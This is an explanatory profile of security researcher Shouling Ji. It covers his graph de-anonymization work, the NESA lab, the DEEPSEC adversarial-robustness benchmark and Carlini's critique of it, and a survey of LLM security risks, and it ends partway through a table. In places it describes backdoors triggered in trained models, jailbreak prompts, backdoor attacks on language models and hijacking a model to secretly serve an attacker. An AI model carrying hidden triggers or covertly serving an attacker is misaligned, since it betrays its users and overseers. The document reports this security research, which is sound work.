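# Shouling Ji: career from US doctoral study to AI security research at Zhejiang University

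## Education in China and the United States, and graph privacy research with Raheem Beyah

Shouling Ji (纪守领) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on AI security and data privacy. He is a Qiushi Distinguished Professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, where he directs the Network System Security and Privacy Research Lab (NESA). He previously earned two doctorates in Atlanta, both on subjects other than AI.

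AI security is the study of how people can attack machine learning systems, make them leak data or misuse them, and how to defend against this. Much of the field concerns a few kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a photo of a stop sign with a few changed pixels. A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its safety training should prevent. Data leaks are closest to Ji's earlier work in Atlanta, where he studied how much a dataset reveals about people after its owner removes their names.

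### Degrees

Ji earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Heilongjiang University in northeastern China. An author note written while he was a doctoral student, included in a listing by the Italian bookseller Hoepli, dates them to 2007 and 2010. He received the bachelor's degree with honors, according to NESA Lab's *Shouling Ji*, an undated profile that mentions a 2021 award.

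He then earned a PhD in computer science at Georgia State University in August 2013, with Yingshu Li as adviser. His dissertation, *Data Collection and Capacity Analysis in Large-scale Wireless Sensor Networks*, is about networks of sensors that send their readings by radio to a collection point. Nearby sensors interfere with each other if they transmit at the same time, so they need a schedule, which determines how much data the network can deliver in a given time. Ji designed schedules for collecting either a single round of readings or a continuous stream, including for networks whose links work only some of the time. He also designed an algorithm for networks without central control or a shared clock, and proved that it achieves a capacity of the same order as centralized, synchronized algorithms, however large the network.

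Ji earned his second PhD, in electrical and computer engineering, from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), also in Atlanta. The university dates his dissertation, *Evaluating the security of anonymized big graph/structural data*, to 8 January 2016, 29 months after the first. Neither university gives an enrollment date, but Ji was publishing from Georgia Tech by November 2014. His subject had moved from getting data through a network to what a network's structure reveals about the people in it. Some of the method carried over, since in both dissertations he models networks as graphs and proves what holds as the graph grows.

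Georgia Tech lists Matthieu R. Bloch as Ji's adviser, but Bloch is not an author of any of the graph privacy papers described below. Raheem Beyah, a Georgia Tech professor of electrical and computer engineering, co-wrote all of them.

In 2012, while still at Georgia State, Ji received the Chinese Government Award for Outstanding Self-Financed Students Abroad, which is for students who study abroad without a state scholarship. He was also a research intern at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. The only source for the award and the internship is NESA Lab's profile, which does not date the internship. The internship may well have taken place during his Georgia Tech years, because researchers at that center co-wrote papers with him in 2014 and 2015.

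### Why a network without names still identifies people

A social network is a mathematical graph in which points stand for people and the lines between them stand for friendships, messages or meetings. Companies share such graphs with partners and researchers, usually after removing names and other personal details. De-anonymization means working out which people the records belong to.

In an invented network of six people, Ana is friends with Ben, Chloe and Dev. Ben is also friends with Chloe and Finn, and Dev is also friends with Eva. There are no other friendships. A messaging company publishes this network with the numbers 1 to 6 in place of the names. An attacker who has seen the same people's friend lists on another site can match every number to a name in a minute. Only two of the numbers have three contacts, so they must be Ana and Ben. Ben is the one with a contact who has no other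 contacts, and that contact is Finn. The contact Ana and Ben share is Chloe, Ana's remaining contact is Dev, and Dev's other contact is Eva.

The friendships on two sites rarely match this closely. Suppose the friendship between Ana and Chloe is missing from the second site. No assignment of names to numbers then fits perfectly, but the attacker can try all 720 and, for each one, count the friendships that appear on only one site. The correct assignment and one that swaps Chloe and Finn tie for best, with one mismatch each. Both identify Ana, Ben, Dev and Eva correctly.

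As networks grow beyond six people, the number of possible assignments soon exceeds what any computer can check. In real networks, a large share of the friendships may also appear in only one of the two graphs.

### How much of a network an attacker can name

Narayanan and Shmatikov had re-identified members of a large social network in 2009, and in 2012 Srivatsa and Hicks had used social networks to identify people in records of their movements. Little theory explained why these attacks worked. The existing analysis assumed that every pair of people is equally likely to be connected, but in real networks a few members have thousands of contacts and many have one.

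Ji, Weiqing Li and Beyah at Georgia Tech and Mudhakar Srivatsa at IBM published *Structural Data De-anonymization* at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) in November 2014. The paper contained a theory for networks with any distribution of contacts per person, along with a new attack. They assumed one true graph of *n* people, of which the published graph and the attacker's graph are both incomplete copies. In the simplest case, each true connection appears in each copy with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. Two people with *a* and *b* contacts are connected with a probability of about *ab*/2*m*, where *m* is the total number of connections.

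The error of an assignment is then the number of mismatched neighbors, summed over everyone. In the paper's ten-person illustration, the correct assignment has an error of 20, and exchanging two people raises it to 28. The central theorem gives conditions under which the chance that any wrong assignment does as well as the correct one falls to zero as *n* grows. The proof is a counting argument. An assignment that misplaces *k* people compares each of their connections with that of an unrelated pair, which raises the expected error. The probability that chance cancels this increase shrinks exponentially, fast enough to outweigh the number of such assignments, which is at most *n* to the power *k*.

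One of the conditions is that *p* must exceed (*h* − *l*)/(*h* − *hl*), where *h* and *l* are the highest and lowest probabilities of a connection between any two members. If some members have thousands of contacts and others have one, *l* is a tiny fraction of *h* and the threshold is close to 1, so the two copies would have to be almost identical. In their study of real data, Ji and colleagues considered the individual probabilities too hard to determine, so they used the network's average density instead. The percentages they calculated depend on this substitution, which lowers the threshold to almost zero.

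They applied the theory to 26 real networks, among them social networks, email records, scientific collaborations and maps of internet routing. For each they calculated the smallest share of members that an attacker could in principle identify from structure alone. Five of the 26 show the range:

| Network | Average contacts | Members with at most one contact | Identifiable at *p* = 0.5 | At *p* = 0.8 | At *p* = 0.95 |
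|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orkut | 76.3 | 2.2% | 41.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Google+ | 38.7 | 5.4% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| Gowalla | 9.7 | 25.2% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 54.8% |
| YouTube | 5.3 | 53.1% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 36.4% |
| EuAll (email) | 3.0 | 83.7% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 27.6% |

People with many contacts are easy to find, but people with only one are hard to find because a single connection gives almost no information about them. The network's overall density matters less. Google+ and Skitter, a map of internet routing, are about equally dense, but at *p* = 0.6 the share is 41.8% for Google+ and 23.1% for Skitter, which has far more poorly connected nodes.

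These are calculations. An actual attacker has to find the best assignment without trying them all, so the authors built an algorithm called Optimization-based De-Anonymization (ODA). It works through both graphs in batches of 10 to 30 members, starting with the best connected. For each nameless member, it lists up to ten of the most similar known people. Similarity depends on the number of contacts, how well connected those contacts are, and the distance to the network's most prominent members and to anyone already identified. ODA then picks the combination with the smallest error, keeps the matches whose similarity passes a threshold, and moves on to the next batch. It can start without the few correct matches (landmarks, or seeds) that earlier attacks needed.

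The researchers tested ODA on two datasets. For Gowalla, a social network where people checked in at places, they treated the check-ins of about 200,000 users as the anonymous data, inferred from them who knew whom, and matched the result against the same users' friendships. ODA correctly identified 77.7% to 83.3% of the users. On the Google+ dataset, with 4.7 million users and 90.8 million connections, it correctly identified 86.9% to 95.5%. On a single PC, the average run took 3.39 minutes for Gowalla and 6.49 hours for Google+. The attacks by Srivatsa and Hicks had taken between half an hour and 6.7 hours for 125 people.

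The Google+ result is weaker evidence than the Gowalla result, despite its higher numbers. The researchers had only one Google+ graph, so they made both the "anonymous" copy and the attacker's copy by randomly deleting connections from it, at values of *p* from 0.5 to 0.9. This matches the theory's assumptions exactly, but real sites do not differ from each other at random. The Gowalla test is closer to a real attack because its two graphs came from different kinds of behavior. However, both graphs contained the same people, which an attacker could seldom count on. The researchers expected some loss of accuracy where the two groups differ slightly, and left estimating the overlap to future work. *Structure based Data De-anonymization of Social Networks and Mobility Traces*, a related paper by Ji, Li and colleagues, describes an adaptive version of another attack for cases where the attacker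 does not know how much the groups overlap.

The theory also gives a lower bound far below the attack's actual success rate. At *p* = 0.5, it guarantees that 29.7% of Google+ users can be identified, but ODA identified at least 86.9%. A data owner who relied on this bound would badly underestimate the danger.

Ji and colleagues advised data owners to ask whether the recipient needs the graph or could work with a summary. If a graph is necessary, they suggested releasing only part of it or removing some of its connections. They also advised testing the graph for vulnerability before release and limiting the automated collection of public profiles, since attackers get their second graph that way. They announced plans for a platform for publishing such data securely.

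### Testing the defenses

A first version of the platform appeared nine months later, at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2015. In *SecGraph*, Ji, Li and colleagues presented an open-source system that lets a data owner anonymize a graph, measure how useful it still is, and then attack it. Beyah was again a co-author, with Prateek Mittal of Princeton and Xin Hu of IBM.

SecGraph contains 11 anonymization algorithms, 19 measures of usefulness and 15 de-anonymization attacks. Some of the algorithms add and delete connections. Others make each person structurally indistinguishable from several others (k-anonymity), merge people into clusters, rewire the graph by random walks, or add calibrated noise (differential privacy). Twelve of the measures concern properties of the graph itself and seven concern how well it still serves particular applications, according to NESA Lab's *SecGraph*.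 Researchers had mostly tested their own methods on their own data. SecGraph makes the methods easier to compare because anyone can run every attack against every defense in the same system.

All 11 defenses were vulnerable to several or all of the attacks. Most defenses at least partly preserved most of the graph's properties but lost some of its usefulness for applications. No attack was best in every case, since the outcome depended on the density of the graph, how similar the attacker's data were, and the rules of thumb the attack used. A defense's vulnerability depended on how much usefulness it preserved, and of which kind. This last result is the most important because it explains the others. A published graph is useful to researchers to the extent that it resembles the original, and attackers exploit that resemblance. A better algorithm can improve the trade-off between usefulness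 and privacy, but it is hard to see how one could eliminate it.

Sharad (2016) reached a similar conclusion in a Cambridge dissertation, *Learning to de-anonymize social networks*, complaining that the belief in anonymization as a practical solution to the privacy problem "refuses to die" despite the evidence.

SecGraph had its own gaps, including an evaluation that ignored how many members an attacker can name at the outset, which makes a large difference to the result. Ji and Beyah returned to the system four years later in *ShareSafe* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2019), which redesigned and re-evaluated it. The paper came out in a journal that Ji has helped to edit since 2014.

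### Beyah, and the end of the joint work

Beyah earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2003. His research covers network security, privacy and the security of cyber-physical systems, which are computers that control physical equipment. He also co-founded Fortiphyd Logic, an industrial cybersecurity company. He became dean of Georgia Tech's College of Engineering in 2021. Since 1 November 2025 he has been provost and executive vice president for academic affairs, the university's chief academic officer.

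Beyah and Ji kept publishing together for at least five years, from 2014 to 2019, by which time Ji was working in Hangzhou and kept an adjunct post at Georgia Tech. *De-SAG* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the journal version of an attack from Ji's second dissertation, appeared the same year as ShareSafe. The attack combined the structure of a network with its members' attributes, such as the employer or home town listed on their profiles. In the dissertation, Ji described it as the first attack to use both. Ting Wang, the second author, also built the DEEPSEC platform with Ji for testing attacks on AI models.

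## Posts and honors at Zhejiang University, and the NESA lab

Ji completed his second dissertation in January 2016, and by the end of that year he was running a lab in Hangzhou. The first visitor listed in NESA Lab's *News* is Zhiyun Qian of the University of California, Riverside, who visited in December 2016. The lab does not say when Ji joined Zhejiang University's College of Computer Science and Technology or what his first title there was.

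He was a Qiushi Distinguished Professor by the time NESA Lab last updated his profile, in November 2021 or later. *Qiushi* (求是) means "seeking truth" and was the name of the academy, founded in 1897, that grew into Zhejiang University. The university now uses it for its own named professorships. Another title, Qiushi Chair Professor, seems to rank higher. Two of the university's security researchers, Kui Ren and Wenliang Du, hold it, and both are fellows of ACM and IEEE, the two main international computing societies.

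In February 2018, NESA Lab announced that Ji had also won a place in the National 1000 Young Talents Program. This was the Thousand Talents Plan's branch for younger researchers. The Chinese government used the plan to recruit scientists from abroad.

Ji may no longer hold the adjunct research post at Georgia Tech. The only evidence for it is his profile, where the lists of committee work stop in 2020. After their 2019 papers on graph privacy, however, he and Beyah published together every year through 2025, mostly on the security of software and connected devices, according to NESA Lab's *Selected Publication (Full Publication)*. One of their 2025 papers is about finding the fault behind a crash in a device's built-in software, and another is about bugs in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

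Ji joined the database technical committee of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national professional society for computing, in 2017 and its blockchain committee in 2018. In April 2023 the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics & Security* invited him to become an associate editor. He has also helped choose papers for major conferences. Three leading security conferences invited him to join their program committees: CCS for 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2024, NDSS for 2022, and USENIX Security for 2024. The AI conference IJCAI invited him to be a senior committee member for 2021.

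### Security research at the university

Ji arrived as Zhejiang University was expanding in security. In 2016 it became one of the first Chinese universities allowed to award graduate degrees in cyberspace security as a separate field, according to *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, an information form from around 2025 about the university's cybersecurity research center. The university opened the center in 2017 and a School of Cyber Science and Technology in 2019, so Ji's lab is slightly older than both.

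The school's first dean, Kui Ren, was previously a named professor at the University at Buffalo in New York. He works on data security, AI security and the security of smart devices and vehicles. By 2024 he was dean of the College of Computer Science and Technology, where Ji is a professor, according to *Kui Ren*, a speaker biography from the security conference Black Hat. Ren is also executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security, a research center that China's central government designates as nationally important. Chen Chun, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, directs the laboratory.

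The school has more than 40 teachers, 110 doctoral students and 139 master's students, according to Zhejiang University's *浙江大学网络空间安全学院团队情况介绍表*, a similar form about the school. It has a joint laboratory with Huawei for system and data security and runs more than ten other joint platforms with organizations including Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group and China Unicom. More than 80% of the school's academics earned their doctorates abroad, as Ji did.

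None of this shows that Ji belongs to the school or the state laboratory. He is not among the 35 main members that Zhejiang University lists for the research center, and he does not appear in the news that the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security published in 2024 and early 2025. The university's forms do not show him as a dean or deputy dean. NESA looks like a professor's own research group within the computer science college.

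Ji works with people from these institutions. He and Ren wrote a 2018 article on adversarial examples for the CCF's magazine with Xiang Ling, first author on DEEPSEC. Zhenguang Liu and Kai Bu, both on the list of 35, have also co-authored work with him. The subjects overlap too. In December 2024, NESA students won the top prize in the CCF's student blockchain competition.

### The lab and its members

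NESA Lab aims to make networks safer and more efficient, and to make computer systems "more accountable and less vulnerable to attacks and abuse". It divides its research into four areas.

The first is data-driven security, which covers fraud, cybercrime, passwords and CAPTCHAs. The second, AI and security, includes attacks on machine learning models. In *SirenAttack* (2020), for example, Ji, Beyah, Ting Wang and members of the lab generated adversarial audio examples. The third is software and system security, although the sample topics on the lab's home page are graph privacy, de-anonymization, differential privacy and web privacy. These topics are probably left over from an earlier version of the page, since the lab now publishes far more on software flaws than on graphs. The fourth, data mining, has the loosest connection to security. One result was a 2020 model for predicting traffic.

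The lab's clearest case of practical use is a CAPTCHA system called aCAPTCHA. A typical CAPTCHA shows distorted letters that people can read and programs supposedly cannot, but image recognition models have become good at reading them. aCAPTCHA uses adversarial examples as a defense, making small changes to the image that mislead an attacker's model but leave the text readable for people. Alibaba began using the system on its e-commerce platform in January 2019, according to NESA Lab. Chenghui Shi, who defended a doctoral dissertation at the lab in March 2024, was the first author of a 2020 CCS study on a large-scale deployment of text CAPTCHAs.

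NESA Lab includes Ji, one or more associate professors, and doctoral, master's and undergraduate students. Ji supervises some of the doctoral students jointly with other professors. Several of the lab's lasting collaborations began around the time of visits in its first year. Ting Wang, then at Lehigh University, visited in January and August 2017. Kangjie Lu visited from Georgia Tech in June 2017 and later co-wrote a series of papers on flaws in operating system kernels. Xuhong Zhang of the University of Central Florida visited in September and became one of the group's most frequent co-authors.

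NESA Lab lists 7 publications for 2017, 22 for 2021 and 42 for 2026, all co-authored by Ji. In 2024, 12 of the 30 papers appeared at the four leading security conferences. The 2026 list has five at those conferences and 16 at four AI conferences (ICML, ICLR, ACL and AAAI). Some papers from late 2026 may still be missing, but that would not explain so large a shift toward AI venues.

Ji's role has also changed since Atlanta, where he was usually first author, the position that normally goes to whoever did most of the work. He is last author of 32 of the 42 publications for 2026, a position that in computer science usually goes to the head of the group. The most recent research paper on the list with Ji as first author is *De-Health* (2020), about the privacy of health information online. Since then he has been first author only of two surveys in Chinese, from 2021 and 2022. The recent papers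 are therefore better evidence of what his lab can do than of his own work.

### Awards

Ji's profile credits him with ten best or outstanding paper awards but names only the one from CCS 2021. These are the paper and presentation awards that NESA Lab reports for 2016 and later:

| Date | Award | Subject of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | INFOCOM, best presentation in its session | Comparing how easily graphs can be de-anonymized |
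| May 2017 | INFOCOM, best presentation in its session | Correlations between passwords |
| July 2018 | SCF, best paper | Finding hidden threats in open software with machine learning |
| October 2018 | AISec, best paper | Identifying programmers from their code |
| November 2021 | CCS, best paper | Testing the virtual devices of hypervisors |
| December 2023 | Inscrypt, best student paper | Reducing malicious features in text with language models |
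| 2024 | *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, runner-up for best paper | Checking that a jointly trained model has "unlearned" data |
| August 2024 | IEEE VIS, honorable mention | A visual tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses |
| 2025 | IEEE S&P, distinguished paper | Vulnerabilities in a system for storing large files in software projects |

Only three of these are best-paper awards from before 2022. If the profile's total dates from around the time of the CCS award, most of the ten are probably from Ji's years in Atlanta.

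The AISec paper, by Ningfei Wang, Ji and Ting Wang, extended de-anonymization from social networks to software. It combined features of a program's text and runtime behavior to identify its author. AISec is a workshop held alongside CCS, so the 2021 award from the main conference is more prestigious.

The CCS paper is *V-SHUTTLE* (2021), by Gaoning Pan, Xingwei Lin and colleagues, with Ji as the fifth of nine authors. It concerns hypervisors, the programs that cloud companies use to run many virtual machines on one physical computer. A hypervisor makes each virtual machine behave like a separate computer and keeps customers apart. It also imitates hardware such as network cards and disk controllers. These virtual devices accept data from the virtual machine, which an attacker may control. A flaw in one of them can let the attacker break out of the virtual machine and run code on the physical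 computer, where the attacker may be able to reach other customers' data.

Fuzzing can find such flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new parts of the code and varies it further. Virtual devices are hard to fuzz because they often fetch a block of data from the virtual machine's memory, find in it the address of a second block, fetch that one, and so on. A random address almost never leads to a valid block, so the device stops reading and the fuzzer never tests the code that handles the later blocks.

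V-Shuttle intercepts these reads and supplies a block of test data, whatever address the device reads from. The device can then follow the whole chain, and nobody has to write out the format of its data by hand, so the method scales to many devices. V-Shuttle also keeps a separate pool of test inputs for each type of block, so that it varies a block using others of the same type. Pan and colleagues found 35 previously unknown bugs in QEMU and VirtualBox, two widely used hypervisors. Seventeen of the bugs received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

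The count is strong evidence because both programs were widely used and other researchers had already fuzzed them. Many bugs of this kind only crash the hypervisor, so the count does not mean that an attacker could have escaped from a virtual machine in 35 ways. Pan and Ji have continued this line of research with a paper on attacks against hypervisors at NDSS in 2026.

The lab also built UNIFUZZ (2021), a common system for testing fuzzers, similar to SecGraph. Ji and his co-authors had already built such systems for password research (PARS, 2015) and the privacy of web searches (OB-WSPES, 2019). The titles of the papers on SecGraph, PARS, OB-WSPES and DEEPSEC (2019) all include the word "uniform".

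## Testing attacks and defenses with Ting Wang: the DEEPSEC platform

DEEPSEC, which Ji built with Ting Wang, is the most disputed of these uniform platforms. Wang works on machine learning security and appears to have since moved from Lehigh University to Stony Brook University in New York, whose research portal lists *DEEPSEC* (2019).

The two men have written at least nine papers together. Five date from 2018 to 2020: the AISec paper on identifying programmers, De-SAG, DEEPSEC, SirenAttack and TextBugger. The other four are among the 28 publications in ML Anthology's *Ji, Shouling*, which lists papers at AI conferences. The one from 2021 is about making neural networks easier to interpret. The three from 2023 cover a backdoor attack on models that learn from unlabeled data, a backdoor hidden in the design of the network itself, and a defense against backdoors in language models that learn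 a task from a few examples. The total is probably higher, since ML Anthology leaves out the security conferences.

Ren Pang co-authored all four papers on that list, Changjiang Li and Zhaohan Xi three each, and Tianyu Du two. They were probably students in Ji's or Wang's group at the time. Li and Du also co-authored a 2026 paper with Ji, without Wang.

TextBugger, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2019, extended adversarial examples from images to text. It showed that small changes to spelling and wording could mislead commercial text classifiers of the time, including services that detect abusive comments, while people could still read the text easily. Researchers have since used it as a standard attack for testing text classifiers. Later work has been more skeptical of automatically altered text in general, because the changes sometimes alter the meaning for human readers too,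 in which case the classifier's new answer may be correct.

### How DEEPSEC worked

Research on image classifiers had the same problem that Ji had tried to solve for graph anonymization with SecGraph. There were many attacks and defenses, but each team chose its own data, attacks and limit on how far an attacker could alter an image. Readers therefore could not tell whether a defense that stopped 90% of attacks in one paper was better than one that stopped 70% in another.

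*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) puts the methods into one system and tests them on two standard collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the color photographs of CIFAR-10. The system contains 16 attacks and 13 defenses, according to NESA Lab's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. Eight attacks are untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. The other eight are targeted and succeed only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Ten measures describe how useful an attack is, and five describe how well a defended model still performs its ordinary task.

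To test the defenses, the researchers first trained ordinary models and randomly chose images to alter. They ran the attacks on these models and saved the altered images. They then built a defended version of each model. Finally, they tested the defended models on the saved images, without running any attacks on those models directly, and counted how many images each one classified correctly.

Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defenses were "more or less effective" against existing attacks. They found that most defenses worked against some attacks but none against all, and that defenses which retrain the model usually did better than the rest. Larger changes to an image were not necessarily easier to detect. Combining several defenses did not improve protection overall, but it raised the lower bound.

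### Carlini's objection to the test itself

Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, disagreed with almost all of this. On 26 February 2019, before the conference where DEEPSEC appeared, he began posting objections on DEEPSEC's GitHub page. The authors replied in March, writing as "we" from the account that owns the code, so the replies do not show what Ji or Wang thought individually. In May, Carlini collected his objections in a short paper, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019), which he also presented as a poster at the conference.

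Carlini (2019) objected mainly to the reuse of saved images. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, he compared it to designing a computer that stores the bytes of a number in a bizarre order. All existing malware would fail on such a machine, but only because nobody had yet written malware for it. Similarly, a defended model may resist images made for a different model and still fail as soon as someone attacks it directly.

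The authors answered that their paper states at the start of its second section that it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model but does not know about any defense. They also argued that an attack tailored to a defense depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack of this kind is the best one.

That is a reasonable defense against the demand for 13 tailored attacks, which would have taken a great deal of work. It does not explain why the authors didn't run their 16 existing attacks, unchanged, on the defended models. This would have been much easier, and they said their code could do it for most of the defenses. DEEPSEC therefore measured only transfer, meaning whether images that fool one model also fool another. Carlini agreed that this is worth knowing, but wanted the paper to state the limitation in its abstract and conclusions. He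 reported that a speaker at NDSS had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that defenses hold up against attackers with full access to the model. His objection is valid, and it means the paper's general verdict on defenses does not hold.

### Averages and the strongest attack

DEEPSEC ranked defenses by their average result over many attacks. In an invented example of how this can go wrong, the figures are the share of altered images that a defended model still classifies correctly.

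| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 95% | 90% | 85% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Defense B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

Defense A has the better average, but an attacker who can try all four attacks will use the fourth, under which A classifies only 10% of the images correctly and B classifies 50%. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds four more weak attacks, and A classifies 90% of the images correctly under each, A's average rises to 80% although A is no safer.

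Another problem with DEEPSEC's averages was that they combined attacks with different limits. Some attacks limit how much any one pixel may change, others how many pixels may change, and others the total size of the change. The combined averages didn't match how any real attacker behaves. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would mean an attacker fails 60% of the time if they pick the first kind of limit 50% of the time, the second 5% and the third 45%, and then pick a random attack of that kind.

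The choice of average affected the results. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC ranked first a simple form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered images as well as ordinary ones. Earlier direct attacks had shown it to be weaker than the more demanding version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, regardless of how one measures the size of the changes to the images.

The DEEPSEC authors replied to Carlini (2019) in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis*, accepting that security is about the worst case. They said they were interested in relative security, just as people consider Windows 10 safer than Windows XP although neither is safe against every attack. Carlini answered that imperfect defenses can also be compared by their worst cases. With changes of at most 0.031 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, Madry's model kept about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and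 another defense, PixelDefend, kept 9%.

The Windows comparison would work if DEEPSEC had weighted its attacks by how often people face them, because that average would give some indication of ordinary users' risk. But DEEPSEC's weights depend only on which attacks its builders chose to include, so Carlini's objection applies here too.

### Errors in the code

Some of the attacks also worked less well in DEEPSEC than they should have:

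| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Carlini's comparison | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | His own version, run on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official version in CleverHans, a public library of attacks |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

The FGSM result is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same model. FGSM is also one of the simplest attacks. It changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is therefore typical of the code, and chance cannot explain the gap to 66%, which is almost five standard deviations above the average. The comparisons for BIM and PGD are weaker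 evidence because the earlier research may have used models that were easier to attack.

The same 16 runs also support his complaint that DEEPSEC reports no margins of error. If one attack's result can vary by seven points from run to run, many of the smaller differences the paper reports between attacks may be noise.

Carlini checked only one of the defenses, Madry's adversarial training. *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019) lists three departures from the original method. DEEPSEC trained on a mixture of altered and ordinary images instead of altered images alone. It used a much smaller model, although Madry and colleagues had stressed that the method needs a large one. It also went through the MNIST training data 20 times instead of 83.

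The authors admitted the first error, writing that they had "carelessly mixed" the two kinds of images, and promised to correct the code. They did not think the mistake would weaken the defense. They said they had made the other two departures deliberately, because comparing defenses that use different models and different amounts of training would be unfair.

Madry then joined the discussion and largely sided with Carlini. He and his colleagues had found that mixing in ordinary images does make a model less robust. He accepted that giving every defense the same model and the same training time could be a fair comparison, but only if the tester also readjusts each defense's other settings to suit. A comparison run that way would support a claim about which defense does best with a small model and little training, but DEEPSEC claimed more than that.

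Carlini examined four attacks and one defense, and found at least one significant flaw in each. He did not check the other 24 methods, which may be correct. He advised against using the platform to evaluate defenses until someone had checked those methods.

### How far an attacker may change an image

An adversarial example is meaningful only if the correct answer stays the same. If an attacker changes a photo of a cat until it shows a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. Researchers therefore limit how much an attacker can change each pixel, usually to about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. DEEPSEC used limits of 0.1 and 0.2, and up to 0.6 in one test. Carlini (2019), in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful*, pointed out that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid gray.

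The authors replied that there is no standard limit, that papers had used a wide range of values, and that the original FGSM paper had used 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Carlini went through recent papers and found that most used about a third of that or less, while those with higher values tested a whole range. DEEPSEC's choice of 0.1 had a precedent, but not from research on defenses. It put Madry's model at a particular disadvantage, because that model is designed to withstand changes of up to 0.031. The authors were right that an attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. But readers still need to know that a defense failed under conditions it wasn't designed for, and Carlini asked only that evaluators state this.

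The authors said they had used values above 0.1 only to see whether larger changes are easier to detect. DEEPSEC's finding on that question is doubtful because, according to the critique, the test produced an odd result on MNIST, where an attacker with a limit of 0.6 did worse than one with a limit of 0.2. A higher limit should never hurt an attacker, who can still make the smaller change. In an unfinished draft, Carlini attributes a similar anomaly to FGSM, which always takes a single step of the full size. DEEPSEC's finding may therefore reflect how FGSM works more than whether larger changes are easier to detect.

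The draft also contains an objection that the final critique omits. DEEPSEC tuned its detectors separately for each attack, but in practice a defender has to choose the settings before knowing which attack will come. Even after tuning, the detectors' false alarm rates ranged from 1.5% to 9%, which makes their detection rates hard to compare.

DEEPSEC's success rates also put two attacks in the wrong order. LLC is a one-step attack, and ILLC is its stronger, repeated version. Against Madry's defense, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC. But it tested defenses only on images that had already fooled the ordinary model, which were 134 out of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

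### What happened to the platform

There is no sign that the authors published corrected results. The code was last changed on 21 May 2019, and 15 issues were still open in August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*. The description of the code says the authors restructured it to make it more readable and adaptable, but does not mention the promised correction to adversarial training. In January 2026, NESA Lab's page still offered "Version 0.0" for download and did not mention the critique.

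A group led from Tsinghua University took Carlini's criticism into account when it built its own benchmark a year later. The appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) repeats three of his objections to DEEPSEC: it ran attacks on undefended models, contained faulty implementations and reported averages. The group instead ran attacks directly on the defended models, used the original developers' code and trained models, and plotted how accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed to change more of the image.

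Mistakes of this kind are common in the field, and reviewers at a leading conference had accepted DEEPSEC. Five years later, the same conference accepted a defense whose test code contained a bug. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of that code, and the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%.

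## Research and published views on large language models

Ji's broadest publication on language models is *Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a 40-page paper in Chinese that appeared in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* in August 2025. It reviews attacks on these models and defenses against them, from the first stage of training to public use.

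Ji is the last of the survey's nine authors and the corresponding author. He posed the research question, organized the approach to the writing and revised the text. Yi Jiang, a doctoral student, researched the literature and wrote most of the paper, and Yong Yang, another doctoral student, wrote most of the part on defenses. The views in the survey therefore belong to all nine authors, and nothing shows which views Ji contributed.

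Jiang and colleagues submitted the survey in April 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They describe GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the most advanced models, which was no longer true when the survey came out.

### Security, safety and privacy

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both security and safety, so the authors add the English words to distinguish the two meanings. Security covers attacks that damage a model's functioning, by making it give wrong answers or become useless. Safety covers harm that the model does to its users, the company that runs it or the environment. A filter that lets spam through because the spammer misspelled a few words has a security problem, while a chatbot that writes the spam has a safety problem.

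Privacy is a separate branch. The authors' map contains 13 risks in all:

| Branch | Risks |
|---|---|
| Security | Adversarial examples; backdoors; poisoned training data that makes a model worse in general or wrong about particular inputs |
| Safety | Harmful or false content; deliberate misuse; inputs that waste computing power; hijacking, which makes a model secretly do a second job for the attacker |
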